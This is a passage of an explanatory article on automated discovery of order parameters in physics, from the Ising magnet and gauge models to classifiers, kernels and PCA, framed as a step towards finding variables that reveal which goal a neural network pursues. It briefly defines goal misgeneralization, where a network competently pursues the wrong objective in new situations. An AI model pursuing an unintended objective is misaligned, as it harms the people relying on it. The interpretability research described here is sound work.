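# Automatic Discovery of Order Parameters for Goal Formation in Neural Networks

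## Order parameters, and the question of tracking a network's goals

In physics, an order parameter is a quantity whose value shows which phase a large system is in. A phase is a regime of collective behaviour, such as liquid or vapour. A control parameter is a quantity that an experimenter varies from outside, such as temperature or pressure, and a phase transition is an abrupt change in the system's behaviour as the control parameter varies. For boiling water, the order parameter is the density. *Theories of Matter* (2010) subtracts the density at the critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, so the order parameter is positive in the liquid and negative in the vapour.

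There is no general recipe for finding order parameters. Superconductivity has been known since 1911, but it took many years to work out that its order parameter is a complex number (Sethna, 1992, *Order Parameters, Broken Symmetry, and Topology*). Since about 2016, physicists have used machine learning for part of the search. A newer question is whether a similar search could find a quantity inside a neural network that shows which objective the network pursues. Nobody appears to have found such a quantity without human guidance and then validated it.

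### The Ising magnet

The standard test case is the two-dimensional Ising model, a much simplified magnet. Take a square grid with L sites on a side, N = L² in all, and give each site i a spin sᵢ equal to +1 or −1. One complete list of spins is a configuration. With no external magnetic field, its energy is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and J > 0 sets the strength of the coupling. At temperature T, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1, each configuration occurs with probability proportional to e^(−E/T).

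Aligned neighbours lower the energy, so flipping one spin that agrees with all four of its neighbours raises the energy by 8J. At T = J, the flipped configuration is about 3,000 times less likely than the original, but at T = 4J it is only about 7 times less likely. The grid therefore stays mostly aligned at low temperatures and becomes disordered as the temperature rises.

A 30-by-30 grid has 2⁹⁰⁰ configurations, roughly 10²⁷¹. The magnetisation reduces each of them to one number, the average spin:

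m = (1/N) Σ sᵢ

In 1944 Lars Onsager derived the exact critical temperature, 2J/ln(1+√2), or about 2.269J, which Dawid, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences*, use as a reference point for machine-learning methods. Above it the infinite grid has no magnetisation. Below it, the size of m follows an exact formula that *Condensation of Fluctuations in the Ising Model* (2019) gives as

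|m| = [1 − 1/sinh⁴(2J/T)]^(1/8)

With J = 1, this gives 0.99 at T = 1.5, 0.91 at T = 2.0, 0.78 at T = 2.2, 0.61 at T = 2.26 and zero at T = 2.269. Most of the fall happens in the last three per cent of the temperature range.

Symmetry explains why the magnetisation is the right thing to measure. Reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, yet a cold magnet ends up pointing one way or the other. Lev Landau built a general theory on this observation, in which phases differ in their symmetries. The order parameter is a quantity that changes under the symmetry in question (Wen, 2016, *Zoo of quantum-topological phases of matter*). The magnetisation is such a quantity because reversing all the spins reverses its sign.

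There are too many configurations (10²⁷¹) to enumerate, so physicists sample them by Monte Carlo simulation. *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011) describes the simplest procedure, the Metropolis algorithm. The computer picks a spin at random and flips it if the flip lowers the energy. If the flip would raise the energy by ΔE, the computer makes it only with probability e^(−ΔE/T). Repeating this many times yields a collection of typical configurations at each temperature, and most of the automated methods use such collections as their raw data.

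### Blurred transitions and hidden order

The transition is sharp only on an infinite grid; a finite grid shows a crossover (*Fluctuation relations for equilibrium states with broken discrete symmetries*, 2012). On a finite grid, upward and downward configurations also cancel, so the average of m is exactly zero at every temperature. Chan, Dłotko and colleagues (2026), in *Topological signatures of criticality*, therefore follow the usual practice of plotting the average of |m| instead. But this average never quite reaches zero. At very high temperature, where the spins are nearly independent, it is about 0.08 on a 10-by-10 grid and 0.008 on a 100-by-100 grid.

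The transition blurs because the distance over which spins are correlated grows without limit near the critical temperature, but a finite grid caps it. This shifts the apparent transition temperature from the true one by an amount that shrinks, to leading order, as 1/L. Physicists simulate several grid sizes, check that the curve steepens as the grid grows, and extrapolate to an infinite grid.

Some transitions cannot be detected from any average of individual spins. Franz Wegner constructed the classic examples, which he revisits in *Duality in generalized Ising models* (2014). In three dimensions, the spins sit on the edges of a cubic lattice, and the energy depends on the product of the four spins around each square face. Flipping all the spins on the edges that meet at one corner leaves the energy unchanged, because each face touching that corner contains exactly two of those edges, so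 its product stays the same. Since this symmetry holds independently at every corner, single spins average to zero at all temperatures.

The model nevertheless has a true transition, which *Dynamic scaling of topological ordering in classical systems* (2017) places at a temperature of about 1.313 in units of its coupling. The order shows up only in the product of the spins around a closed loop, which physicists call a Wilson loop. As the loop grows, the average of this product shrinks exponentially with the loop's perimeter in the cold phase and with the area it encloses in the hot phase. *Geometric analysis of Ising models, Part III* (2025) completes the proof that the switch between these two behaviors is sharp. The two-dimensional version, a common benchmark for machine learning, has no transition at any non-zero temperature, because, as Dawid and colleagues note, its crossover temperature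 falls to zero as the system grows.

Physicists call this kind of non-local order topological. Wen describes distinct quantum phases that have the same symmetries, so no local order parameter can distinguish them. If a network's objective similarly lay in a relation among many units, searching the units one at a time would miss it.

### Networks, policies and goals

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the network's weights, and the intermediate results it computes for each input are its activations. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each of which moves the output towards a better score. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. In reinforcement learning, the network acts as a policy, a rule that turns an observation into an action, and the score is a reward,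 a number researchers assign to outcomes they want.

The training reward does not determine what a policy will do in new situations. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching a red ball. A policy that seeks red things and a policy that seeks round things do equally well in training, and they behave differently only when a red cube appears. As a working definition, goal formation is the process by which training produces one of these policies rather than the other. A goal variable would be an internal quantity that indicates which policy the network has and changes when the objective changes. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization when a network competently pursues the wrong objective in new situations. What counts as having a goal is disputed, but these definitions are enough to state the problem.

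Experiments with successive objectives show that the process has some structure. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on one objective and then another, each made up of two features, and afterwards rated how strongly the agents favoured each feature. When the two objectives shared a feature, the agents came to favour it more strongly, and they favoured the second objective's new feature much less than they did without the overlap. Reversing the order of the objectives changed the result.

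The comparison with the magnet then runs as follows.

| Ising magnet | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Spins | Activations or weights |
| Temperature | Training step |
| Phase | Objective the network pursues |
| Magnetisation | Goal variable, if there is one |

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, draw a similar comparison, with the training epoch as one of their control parameters. They use "phase transition" for any sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour, a looser sense than in physics but a normal one in writing about networks. They object that researchers choose by hand which quantities to monitor, and so can miss real transitions or produce false ones.

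The second row of the table is probably the weakest, because a training step is closer to elapsed time than to temperature. An Ising magnet in equilibrium at T = 2.5 has the same statistics whether it was heated or cooled to that temperature. A network at step 10,000 depends on all the training before it, as the effect of reversing the objectives illustrates.

Still, low-dimensional descriptions of networks exist. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses attention, the operation by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text, and in the simplest case reduces it to two coefficients. One measures how evenly the network pools the whole context, and the other measures how strongly it copies from the previous token (a word or piece of a word). Together they distinguish networks that ignore context, pool it, or attend to the previous token. However, the theorists chose the two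 patterns in advance, and the patterns describe a mechanism rather than an objective. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (2025) suggests that finding the phases of one network may require a second network, based on earlier work in which an autoencoder (a network that compresses data) supplied an order parameter for complex alloys.

### Detecting, naming and governing

A claim to have found an order parameter can mean three different things, and a result on neural networks should be described using only the meaning it supports.

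The least demanding is detection, which means showing that something changed at roughly a given point. Someone who had never heard of magnetisation would see a difference between Ising configurations sampled at T = 2.0 and T = 2.5.

Identifying the quantity that changed is harder, partly because several quantities can change together. Chan and colleagues built an alternative to the magnetisation from the Euler characteristic, which for a pattern of up-spins is roughly the number of separate patches minus the number of holes in them. Half the difference between the up-spin and down-spin values behaves like an order parameter and gives the same critical temperature, though with larger finite-size errors. More than one variable can therefore locate the transition correctly. An explanation based on an order parameter can also be circular. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that an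 order parameter is most convincing when it differs from the metric it is meant to explain. By that standard, a score for how often an agent chooses red objects cannot explain why it chooses them.

The hardest thing to show is that the named quantity governs behaviour. Physicists can test this cleanly in the magnet by applying an external field h, which adds the term −hΣsᵢ to the energy and so acts directly on the magnetisation. The equivalent test for a network is to intervene by changing the candidate quantity inside it and seeing whether the network pursues something else. Reading information out of the network is not enough. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) used simple classifiers, or probes, to recover an agent's subgoals from a network's activations, but Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in *Understanding AI from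 the Inside* (2026) that later layers may never use the information a probe can extract. They also caution that interventions can mislead, since deleting the information may change nothing if the network holds a second copy, and pushing activations in a chosen direction may alter behaviour through an unintended route.

### What physicists have and training may lack

Automated methods work on the Ising magnet under favourable conditions, and four of them do not carry over to training by default.

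Physicists can draw as many samples as they like at each setting. *Fluctuation relations for equilibrium states with broken discrete symmetries* used ten million values on a 10-by-10 grid for one set of magnetisation histograms. A training run, however, yields one set of weights per checkpoint, and feeding in more inputs only produces more activations from those same weights. In *Condensation of Fluctuations in the Ising Model*, a single long simulation of a cold magnet gave a distribution of m with one peak, while an ensemble of independent samples gave two, one for each direction. The single simulation alone would not have shown that the other ordered state existed. Likewise, one training run may exhibit one objective without revealing the alternatives.

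Distinguishing a transition from a merely steep curve requires looking at the large-size limit, meaning how the curve changes as the system grows. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that changing the obvious measures of size in machine learning, such as width, depth and parameter count, gives a different kind of model instead of a larger version of the same system. They studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later generalises, using addition that wraps around at a prime number p, and treated p as the size. Their internal order parameter measured how far the variation in the network's activations concentrates in a few directions. The addition experiment alone took 6,500 runs of a two-layer network, covering 13 primes, 10 training fractions (the share of examples used for training) and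 50 random seeds for each combination. The curves steepened as p grew and crossed near a training fraction of 0.4, which is decent evidence for more than a smooth crossover, although Bi and colleagues could not establish whether the change is continuous or a jump. It is unclear what quantity could serve as the size in a similar test of a network's goals.

Networks also lack known symmetries that would help researchers find an order parameter. In a magnet, spin reversal relates the two magnetised states, so physicists know what kind of quantity to look for. Researchers know of no comparable general operation that turns a network seeking red things into one seeking round things. The symmetries that networks do have mostly make the search harder. Renumbering a layer's units and moving their weights with them leaves the network's function unchanged, so unit 17 in one run has no particular counterpart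 in the next. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) identifies such permutations, together with rotations, as an obstacle to defining a unique order parameter for internal layers. Barez and colleagues report that even within a run, a probe trained at one checkpoint degrades at another because the features drift.

Finally, physicists can check a method against models whose answers they already know. *Machine Learning Meets Quantum Physics* (Das Sarma, Deng and Duan, 2019) describes the earliest work of this kind, in which researchers trained a classifier on the Ising model and could compare its estimate of the critical temperature with the known value of 2.269. No network has an exact solution for its goal variable. The closest substitute is a controlled training run, in which researchers switch the rewarded feature at a chosen step and test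 whether a method recovers the switch. They then know what they rewarded and when, but they still have to establish separately what the network came to pursue.

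## Learning from labelled phases, and reading what the classifier learned

The first automated methods used supervised learning. Physicists label configurations from two known phases, train a classifier to tell the phases apart, and use it to locate the transition. This is detection, in the terms used above. Identifying the order parameter takes further work, because a high score does not show which property of the configurations the classifier used.

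### The recipe

Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, applied a simple form of the procedure to a 28-by-28 Ising magnet with J = 1. They sampled configurations at temperatures below 1.6, deep in the ordered phase, and above 2.9, deep in the disordered phase. They labelled each one with its phase and trained a neural network to output P, the probability that a configuration belongs to a given phase. Then they ran the network on configurations from temperatures in between, averaged P at each temperature, and took the transition temperature to be where the average crosses one half. One version of the network gave 2.25 ± 0.25; the exact value is 2.269.

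The training doesn't force the crossing to be at the true transition temperature, T = 2.269. A network that switched at T = 1.8 or T = 2.7 would fit the training labels just as well. The crossing ends up near 2.269 because the magnetisation and related quantities change fastest there. On a very large grid, any threshold on |m| below 0.61 gives a temperature within half a per cent of the true value.

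Carrasquilla and Melko (2016) did the earliest work of this kind in *Machine learning phases of matter*, training a network on configurations at temperatures spread widely on both sides of the transition. The network had one hidden layer, with 100 units between the input and the output, each receiving every spin. It correctly classified 94 per cent of new configurations on a 10-by-10 grid and up to 99 per cent on a 40-by-40 grid.

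Carrasquilla and Melko also analysed how the classifier's output changes with grid size. Near the transition, the distance over which spins are correlated grows as |T − T_c|^(−ν), where T_c is the critical temperature and ν is 1 in theory for this magnet. If the classifier's average output depends only on the ratio of that distance to the grid size L, the curves for all grid sizes should overlap when the output is plotted against (T − T_c)L^(1/ν). They estimated ν = 1.0 ± 0.2 from this overlap, and T_c = 2.266 ± 0.002 by extrapolating the crossing temperature to an infinite grid.

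Labels on both sides of a known transition already contain much of the answer, so this result is less impressive than it looks. Carrasquilla and Melko avoided this problem in a second test by applying the same network, without retraining, to Ising configurations from a triangular lattice, where each spin has six neighbours and the exact critical temperature is 4/ln 3 (about 3.641). On a lattice with 30 sites per side, the outputs for the two phases crossed at 3.636. An analysis of several lattice sizes gave 3.65 ± 0.01.

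To explain the transfer, they designed a toy network by hand with only three hidden units. Each unit outputs 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The conditions are m > ε, m < −ε and m > −ε, where ε is a small threshold. Writing the three outputs as h₁, h₂ and h₃, the network computes two scores:

ordered = 2h₁ + h₂ − h₃

disordered = −2h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃

A configuration with most spins up gives h = (1, 0, 1), with scores of 1 for "ordered" and −1 for "disordered". One with most spins down gives (0, 1, 0) and scores of 1 and −2. One with m near zero gives (0, 0, 1) and scores of −1 and 1. The network therefore picks "ordered" exactly when |m| exceeds ε. This rule does not use the lattice structure, and on the triangular magnet it gave a critical temperature of 3.634. When Carrasquilla and Melko trained a three-unit network from random starting weights, the input to each hidden unit became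 approximately a linear function of m, as in the hand-built network. This is good evidence that the small network had found the order parameter.

### A gauge theory without a local order parameter

Carrasquilla and Melko also tried the two-dimensional version of Wegner's model. At zero temperature, the product of the four spins around every square is +1, while at infinite temperature the spins are random. The network that had worked on the magnet did no better than guessing at telling the two apart.

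They replaced it with a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole grid. It correctly classified all 10,000 test configurations of a 512-spin system. This could mean that it had learned the topological order, the non-local pattern of closed loops that characterises the cold state.

Two altered test sets show that the network had not learned to detect topological order. For the first, Carrasquilla and Melko flipped spins at regular intervals, which preserved the topological order but made some of the local products −1. The network put most of the altered cold states in the hot phase, and its overall accuracy fell to 50 per cent with a flip every two squares and 55 per cent with a flip every eight. For the second, they cut cold configurations into four pieces and joined pieces from different configurations. This broke the extended loops but left nearly all the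 local products at +1, and the network still classified the results as cold with high confidence.

The network was only checking for squares with the wrong product. That is enough to score 100 per cent, because each square in a random configuration has the right product with probability one half, and the chance that all 256 do is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The score is therefore not evidence about topology. The shortcut still has some use. On a grid of N spins, wrong products start to appear when N e^(−2J/T) reaches about 1, at T ≈ 2J/ln N, and a hand-built classifier that looks only for wrong products tracked this logarithmic drift of the crossover with grid size.

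### Energy in place of magnetisation

Even for the ordinary magnet, a classifier may not use the order parameter. Wetzel and Scherzer tested this with a network whose first stage processes one small window of the grid at a time. A second stage averages the results over all windows, and a third turns the average into a probability. They varied the window size and measured the loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to the correct label, on new configurations.

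| Window | Loss on new configurations | Quantity the network used |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 (whole grid) | 0.023 | Not restricted |
| 1 × 2 | 0.0000001 | Average product of neighbouring spins |
| 1 × 1 | 0.19 | Size of the magnetisation |
| Random guessing | 0.69 | None |

The small windows make the network's decision easier to interpret. With a window of one spin, the first stage can compute only a function f(s) of that spin. Because s is either +1 or −1, any such function can be written as f(s) = a + bs. Its average over the grid is a + bm, so the network's output can depend on the configuration only through m. A plot of the network's final score against the configurations showed that it was close to w|m| + c, with w and c constants.

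A window of two neighbours adds one new term, the product of the two spins. The average of that product over the grid is proportional to the energy per site. The two-spin network's score followed this average almost perfectly and showed no such relation to |m|.

The network that used the energy classified the phases better than the one that used the magnetisation, and gave a better estimate of the transition (2.25 ± 0.25, against 2.5 ± 0.5). The energy changes steeply at the transition, but it is not an order parameter in Landau's sense, because it is non-zero in both phases and stays the same when every spin reverses. *Phase transition encoded in neural network* (2018) found a similar pattern in networks trained to predict temperature. A fully connected network learned the magnetisation, while a convolutional network learned the internal energy and predicted temperature more accurately.

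The training data matter as much as the architecture. Suchsland and Wessel (2018), in *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks*, trained a network with four hidden units on a 32-by-32 magnet, and it reached 98 per cent accuracy by relying on the magnetisation. They then tested it on cold configurations split into two large regions of opposite spin, which often appear when a simulation flips one spin at a time. The two regions cancel, so the magnetisation is near zero although the configuration is highly ordered, and the network misclassified all of them. After retraining with such examples, it classified about half of them correctly. A network with 16 hidden units, trained on more such examples, reached 97 per cent accuracy overall and appeared to use a mixture of energy and magnetisation.

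Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, deliberately used the same effect. They wanted a network with one dominant feature, so they added ordered configurations with unusually low magnetisation to a training set of 300. Every final-layer unit then correlated almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with the energy, both in networks that generalised steadily and in networks that grokked.

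*Randomized-gauge test for machine learning of Ising model order parameter* (2021) tested whether the magnetisation is easy to find only because it is a plain sum of the inputs. It used a physically equivalent magnet in which randomly chosen signs scramble the spins, so the plain sum no longer indicates the phase. The order parameter is instead a sum in which each spin is multiplied by its sign. Networks trained on scrambled configurations with temperature labels still extracted the order parameter and the energy, and their weights contained information about the hidden signs.

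This is encouraging for a search inside neural networks, where nobody expects a goal variable to be a plain sum of activations. But the result depends on the signs staying the same across the data. If every configuration had its own random signs, the spins would look random at all temperatures. Separate training runs have a milder version of this problem, because each run arranges its units differently.

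The energy example also suggests a risk. Suppose researchers trained a classifier to separate networks that seek red things from networks that seek round things, and one group had trained for longer. The classifier could score well by measuring some side effect of training time. Balancing training time across the two groups would remove that confounder, but not any that the researchers hadn't thought of.

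### Dependence on the labels

As Das Sarma and colleagues point out, supervised learning requires users to know in advance how to categorise their data. To label phases, users must know that there are two and roughly where each one lies. A two-way classifier has no output for a third phase, so it will divide its probability between the other two.

Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2020), in *Phase Detection with Neural Networks*, found a way to check labels after training. They studied a chain of 12 sites on which particles hop and repel their neighbours, and asked which training examples most affected the network's answer on a given test example. The direct method is to delete one training example, retrain, and see how the test loss changes. Since retraining for every example is too expensive, they estimated the change with an influence function:

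I = (1/n) gᵀ H⁻¹ g′

n is the number of training examples, g is the gradient of the test example's loss with respect to the network's weights, g′ is the same gradient for the training example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. A large positive value means that removing the training example would make the test prediction worse.

In one experiment, the network distinguished a liquid-like phase from a phase in which occupied and empty sites alternate. The order parameter is the average difference in density between neighbouring sites, which is zero in the liquid. All the liquid training examples had roughly equal influence for test states in the liquid, but for test states in the alternating phase, the most helpful examples were those with a similar order parameter.

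That alone could mean only that the network had grouped states by interaction strength, which rises together with the order parameter. So Dawid and colleagues tested the network on states with an additional longer-range repulsion, which moves the transition from an interaction strength of 1 to 1.85. The most helpful training examples still matched the test states in their order parameter, but no longer in their interaction strength. This is hard to explain unless the network used something close to the order parameter.

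Dawid and colleagues then assigned only two labels to data containing three phases. When the labels were "liquid" and "not liquid", the influence values split the second class into two groups, which correctly indicated an unlabelled phase. When they instead grouped the liquid with the intermediate phase, no split appeared, and the pattern suggested overfitting. The method can therefore reveal a missing phase, but the absence of a split does not rule one out. *Unsupervised machine learning of topological phase transitions from experimental data* (2021) applied the same idea to a classifier for laboratory measurements, treating separate groups within one class as a sign of improper labelling.

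Influence functions work with any network architecture and require no assumptions about the form of the order parameter. However, they do not provide a formula for it, so a physicist has to look at the examples that the network treats as similar and work out what they share.

### Adversarial changes

A classifier can also rely on the right quantity unevenly. Jiang, Lu and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Phases of Matter*, trained a classifier on Ising configurations of 900 spins to more than 97 per cent accuracy, then searched for small changes that would reverse its answer. In one case, flipping a single spin changed the size of the magnetisation only from 0.791 to 0.789, but moved the classifier from 72 per cent confidence in the ordered phase to 60 per cent confidence in the disordered one.

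The configuration was already fairly close to the boundary between the phases, since a magnetisation of 0.79 is typical of T ≈ 2.2, but the example still exposes a fault in the classifier. Each spin contributes equally to the magnetisation, whereas the classifier gave some positions much more weight than others. The flipped spin had the fourth-largest weight of all 900.

Jiang and colleagues obtained a stronger result with a classifier that identified topological phases of a simulated quantum material with about 99 per cent accuracy on validation data. After about eight rounds of small adjustments to an input, the classifier assigned it to the wrong phase with 98 per cent confidence. Directly calculating the quantity that defines the phase still gave the correct phase.

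Retraining on adversarial examples improved both classifiers. In the Ising classifier, the standard deviation of the weights across positions fell from 0.88 to 0.20, and the estimated critical temperature improved from 2.255 to 2.268. In the topological classifier, accuracy on adversarial examples rose from about 60 to 98 per cent. Jiang and colleagues caution that this defence covers attacks crafted on the original classifier and may fail against others. Still, the Ising result shows that adversarial examples can help improve a classifier as well as test it, because retraining on them brought the classifier closer to the true order parameter.

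### Support vector machines with tensorial kernels

Some methods make a formula recoverable by restricting what the classifier can compute. Greitemann, Liu and Pollet (2018), in *Probing hidden spin order with interpretable machine learning*, used a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two labelled groups so as to leave the widest possible margin. It scores a new configuration x by comparing it with the training configurations xₖ:

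d(x) = Σₖ λₖ yₖ K(xₖ, x)

The label yₖ is +1 or −1, training sets the weights λₖ, and the kernel K measures similarity. Greitemann and colleagues chose K(xₖ, x) = [φ(xₖ)·φ(x)]², where φ(x) is a list of products of n spin components averaged over the lattice. Multiplying out the square gives

d(x) = Σ C_μν φ_μ(x) φ_ν(x), with C_μν = Σₖ λₖ yₖ φ_μ(xₖ) φ_ν(xₖ)

The trained classifier thus reduces to a table of coefficients, C. In an Ising magnet with n = 1, the only feature is m, and the score is a constant times m².

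The method is more useful for hidden orders, in which the average of every individual spin is zero. Greitemann and colleagues simulated magnets with three perpendicular spins at each site, whose order has the symmetry of a solid such as a tetrahedron. For the tetrahedral case, n = 1 and n = 2 produced only noise, and a clear signal appeared at n = 3. Three spins can be picked in order from a set of three, with repetition, in 27 ways, so C divides into 27-by-27 blocks. Only the blocks in which all three spins were different were non-zero, and these had equal weight. The order parameter is therefore all the products of the three spins' components, summed over the six orderings of the spins, which matches the known answer.

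For an order with the symmetry of an icosahedron, the signal appeared at n = 6. The exact formula contains the golden ratio, 1.61803, and the trained coefficients gave 1.61784 for it. The error stayed low even when the temperature dividing the two labels was off by up to 40 per cent, and 300 configurations were enough to show the block pattern in the tetrahedral case.

The designer specifies the form of the answer, a polynomial of degree n in the spins of a small cluster. *Human-machine collaboration* (2024) notes that the best degree and cluster size are unknown beforehand. Trying larger values quickly requires much more computation, because a cluster of r spins gives rⁿ combinations (729 for the icosahedral case). A product around a very long loop, like the one that distinguishes the phases of Wegner's three-dimensional model, would not fit in any small cluster.

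Later versions rely less on phase labels. In *Identification of hidden order and emergent constraints in frustrated magnets* (2019), configurations can be labelled by the point in parameter space they came from instead of by phase. *Inferring Hidden Symmetries of Exotic Magnets from Detecting Explicit Order Parameters* (2020) uses graph partitioning to group these points after training, so it does not require prior knowledge of the phases.

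### Correlator networks

Miles, Bohrdt and colleagues (2020), in *Correlator Convolutional Neural Networks*, built the restriction into a neural network. They used it to distinguish simulated data from two theories of electrons on a lattice with some electrons missing. In one theory, the hole left by a missing electron displaces spins along its path as it moves, while the other theory describes a fluid of paired spins. Earlier networks had told the two theories apart better than the small differences in simple averages could explain.

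An ordinary convolutional network mixes single-site, two-site and higher-order information in ways that are hard to separate. The network of Miles and colleagues computes each order separately. For a filter f and a snapshot S, the second-order feature at position x is

C⁽²⁾(x) = Σ f(a) f(b) S(x + a) S(x + b)

where the sum runs over pairs of different entries in the filter's window. Averages of these features over the snapshot feed a simple linear classifier.

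To rank the features, Miles and colleagues fixed the filters and retrained the linear classifier with a penalty on its coefficients. A heavy penalty holds every coefficient at zero and accuracy at 50 per cent. As the penalty shrinks, the coefficients of the most useful features become nonzero first. These were the fourth-order features, which accounted for almost all of the accuracy. Their largest terms included two-by-two patterns recognisable as parts of the trail behind a moving hole. The exact filters varied between training runs, but the main patterns recurred.

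Here the designer fixed a three-by-three window and a maximum of four sites. The limit of four has some support, since accuracy stopped improving beyond it. The designer chose the window expecting the relevant correlations to be short-range. *Interpretable correlator Transformer for image-like quantum matter data* (2024) identifies the convolutional structure as an obstacle to detecting global or hidden order and proposes a different architecture.

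A trial on experimental data went less well. The measurements did not resolve both kinds of spin, and the exact number of missing electrons was uncertain. The network's classifications relied only on that number, not on the correlations of interest. Miles and colleagues could see this because the network was readable, and its accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

### A worked case

Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026) automated more of this process in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*. Their network has several parallel branches, each with a differently shaped window. A training penalty, which is larger for larger windows, shuts down branches that the task does not need.

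The method works because each spin is either +1 or −1. A function of two spins therefore has four possible outputs, and the expression a + bs₁ + cs₂ + ds₁s₂ has four adjustable coefficients, so it can reproduce any such function exactly. Adding more products extends this to more spins. Each branch's output, averaged over the grid, must be a weighted sum of average spin products, and ordinary linear regression recovers the weights.

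Cybiński and colleagues applied this method to snapshots of an eight-by-eight array of atoms, taken while experimenters changed the laser settings over several microseconds. Each snapshot recorded every atom in one of two states. Several methods that need no labels had placed a transition at 1.1 microseconds. The researchers labelled the snapshots as before or after that time, and the trained network classified 99.14 per cent of the validation snapshots correctly.

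1. Only the branch with a single-site window stayed active. Its output z can therefore depend only on C, the average spin in the snapshot. Regression gave z = −4.626C + 0.954.
2. The network's answer switched from one class to the other at z = −0.837.
3. Setting −4.626C + 0.954 = −0.837 gives C = 1.791/4.626 = 0.387.

The whole network thus reduces to a test of whether the average spin is above or below 0.387. Nearly all the atoms start the experiment in the same state, and the average spin measures how far they have left it. The phase transition of greater physical interest comes later, when neighbouring atoms settle into an alternating pattern. Calculations place it near 3.2 microseconds for a six-by-six array and 2.6 for a ten-by-ten one. None of the label-free methods that Cybiński and colleagues tried had detected this later transition, so the classifier had learned, very accurately,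 to recognise the atoms' earlier departure from their initial state.

A second dataset gave a more complicated rule. The boundary between the phases was approximately

0.68X² + 0.21X + Z₁ − 0.81Z₂ + 0.35 = 0

where X is the average spin measured in one direction, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the average products of neighbouring and diagonal pairs measured in another. The X² term is closely related to the established order parameter. Yet a network given only the X measurements reached 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 91 per cent for one given only the Z measurements, although physicists do not normally regard either Z₁ or Z₂ as an order parameter for this transition. Cybiński and colleagues conclude that their method finds the quantities most useful for the task, which need not be the order parameter. Many different combinations also worked about equally well, and the penalty selected a simple one.

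The formula also depends on which phases are labelled as negative examples. de Schoulepnikoff, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering quantum phenomena with Interpretable Machine Learning*, searched for an expression that is positive inside a newly found region of atomic-array data and negative in a neighbouring phase. Earlier analysis had pointed to the corners of the array, so they allowed only products of pairs among four corner sites. The search returned x₁x₄ + 2x₂x₃, which separated the two regions. But this expression was also positive in two other phases that the search had not included as negative examples, so the researchers had to subtract another term by hand to exclude them.

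### Siamese networks

*Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks* (Wetzel, Melko and colleagues, 2020) labels pairs of inputs by whether they belong together, so neither input needs a class label. A Siamese network applies the same function f to both inputs and predicts the pair's label. Here, f produces a single number, and the network's output depends only on the squared difference (f(x) − f(x′))². The network can therefore do well only if f takes the same value for all inputs that belong together.

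The examples come from other parts of physics than phases of matter. In one, each pair gave the time and position of an event as two observers in relative motion would record them, or of two unrelated events. The network reached about 92 per cent accuracy on new pairs. Wetzel and colleagues then fitted polynomials to f. A linear fit explained almost none of its variation and a quadratic fit explained 98.9 per cent, with these main terms:

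f ≈ −87.4t² + 88.6x² + 88.6y² + 88.1z² − 60

No other coefficient exceeded 2.5 in size. Up to scale and a constant, the fitted expression is −t² + x² + y² + z², the spacetime interval, which is the same for all observers. When Wetzel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the interval held fixed across all the data, accuracy on new pairs fell to 57 per cent. This suggests that there was no second invariant, although a network too weak to find one would give the same result. When the data were pairs of observations of orbiting particles, the fit recovered the angular momentum.

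This method assumes that one number is enough and that a low-degree polynomial can express it. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes extensions that learn several independent conserved quantities and replace the fixed polynomial with symbolic regression, a search over algebraic expressions.

None of these sets of candidate terms transfers directly to the inside of a neural network. Weighted sums of products of spins can express any function of the spins because each spin has only two values, but activations vary continuously. Averaging over positions makes sense because every site in the magnet plays the same role, but the units of a layer generally play different roles. Researchers would need to choose other candidates, such as directions in activation space, and could find only a goal variable that those candidates can express.

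The Siamese approach requires the least prior knowledge. It would need pairs of networks labelled as having the same objective or different ones, but the labels wouldn't have to say what the objectives are. Someone would still have to establish that two networks share an objective, which training them on the same reward does not guarantee.

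## Finding order parameters in unlabelled data

Unsupervised methods work on the same configurations without phase labels. Each relies instead on an assumption about how an order parameter appears in the data, and fails where that assumption is wrong.

### Why PCA finds the magnetisation

The simplest method is principal component analysis (PCA). It treats each configuration of N spins as a point in N-dimensional space and finds the direction along which the points vary most. Each later direction is the one of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. When every spin averages to zero over the data, the matrix entry in row i and column j is the average of sᵢsⱼ, the product of spins i and j.

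A toy magnet shows why the first direction gives the magnetisation. Suppose that each configuration points up or down overall with equal probability, and that once this overall sign is fixed, the spins are independent with average m or −m. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are then 1, because sᵢ² = 1, and all the others are m². Now multiply the matrix by a vector whose entries are all equal. Each row contributes one 1 and N − 1 copies of m², so this uniform vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue

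λ₁ = 1 + (N − 1)m²

Any vector whose entries sum to zero is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1 − m². The eigenvalues add up to N. With N = 100 and m = 0.9, λ₁ is 81.19, so the uniform direction accounts for about 81 per cent of the variance and each of the other 99 directions accounts for 0.19 per cent. With m = 0, every direction accounts for 1 per cent.

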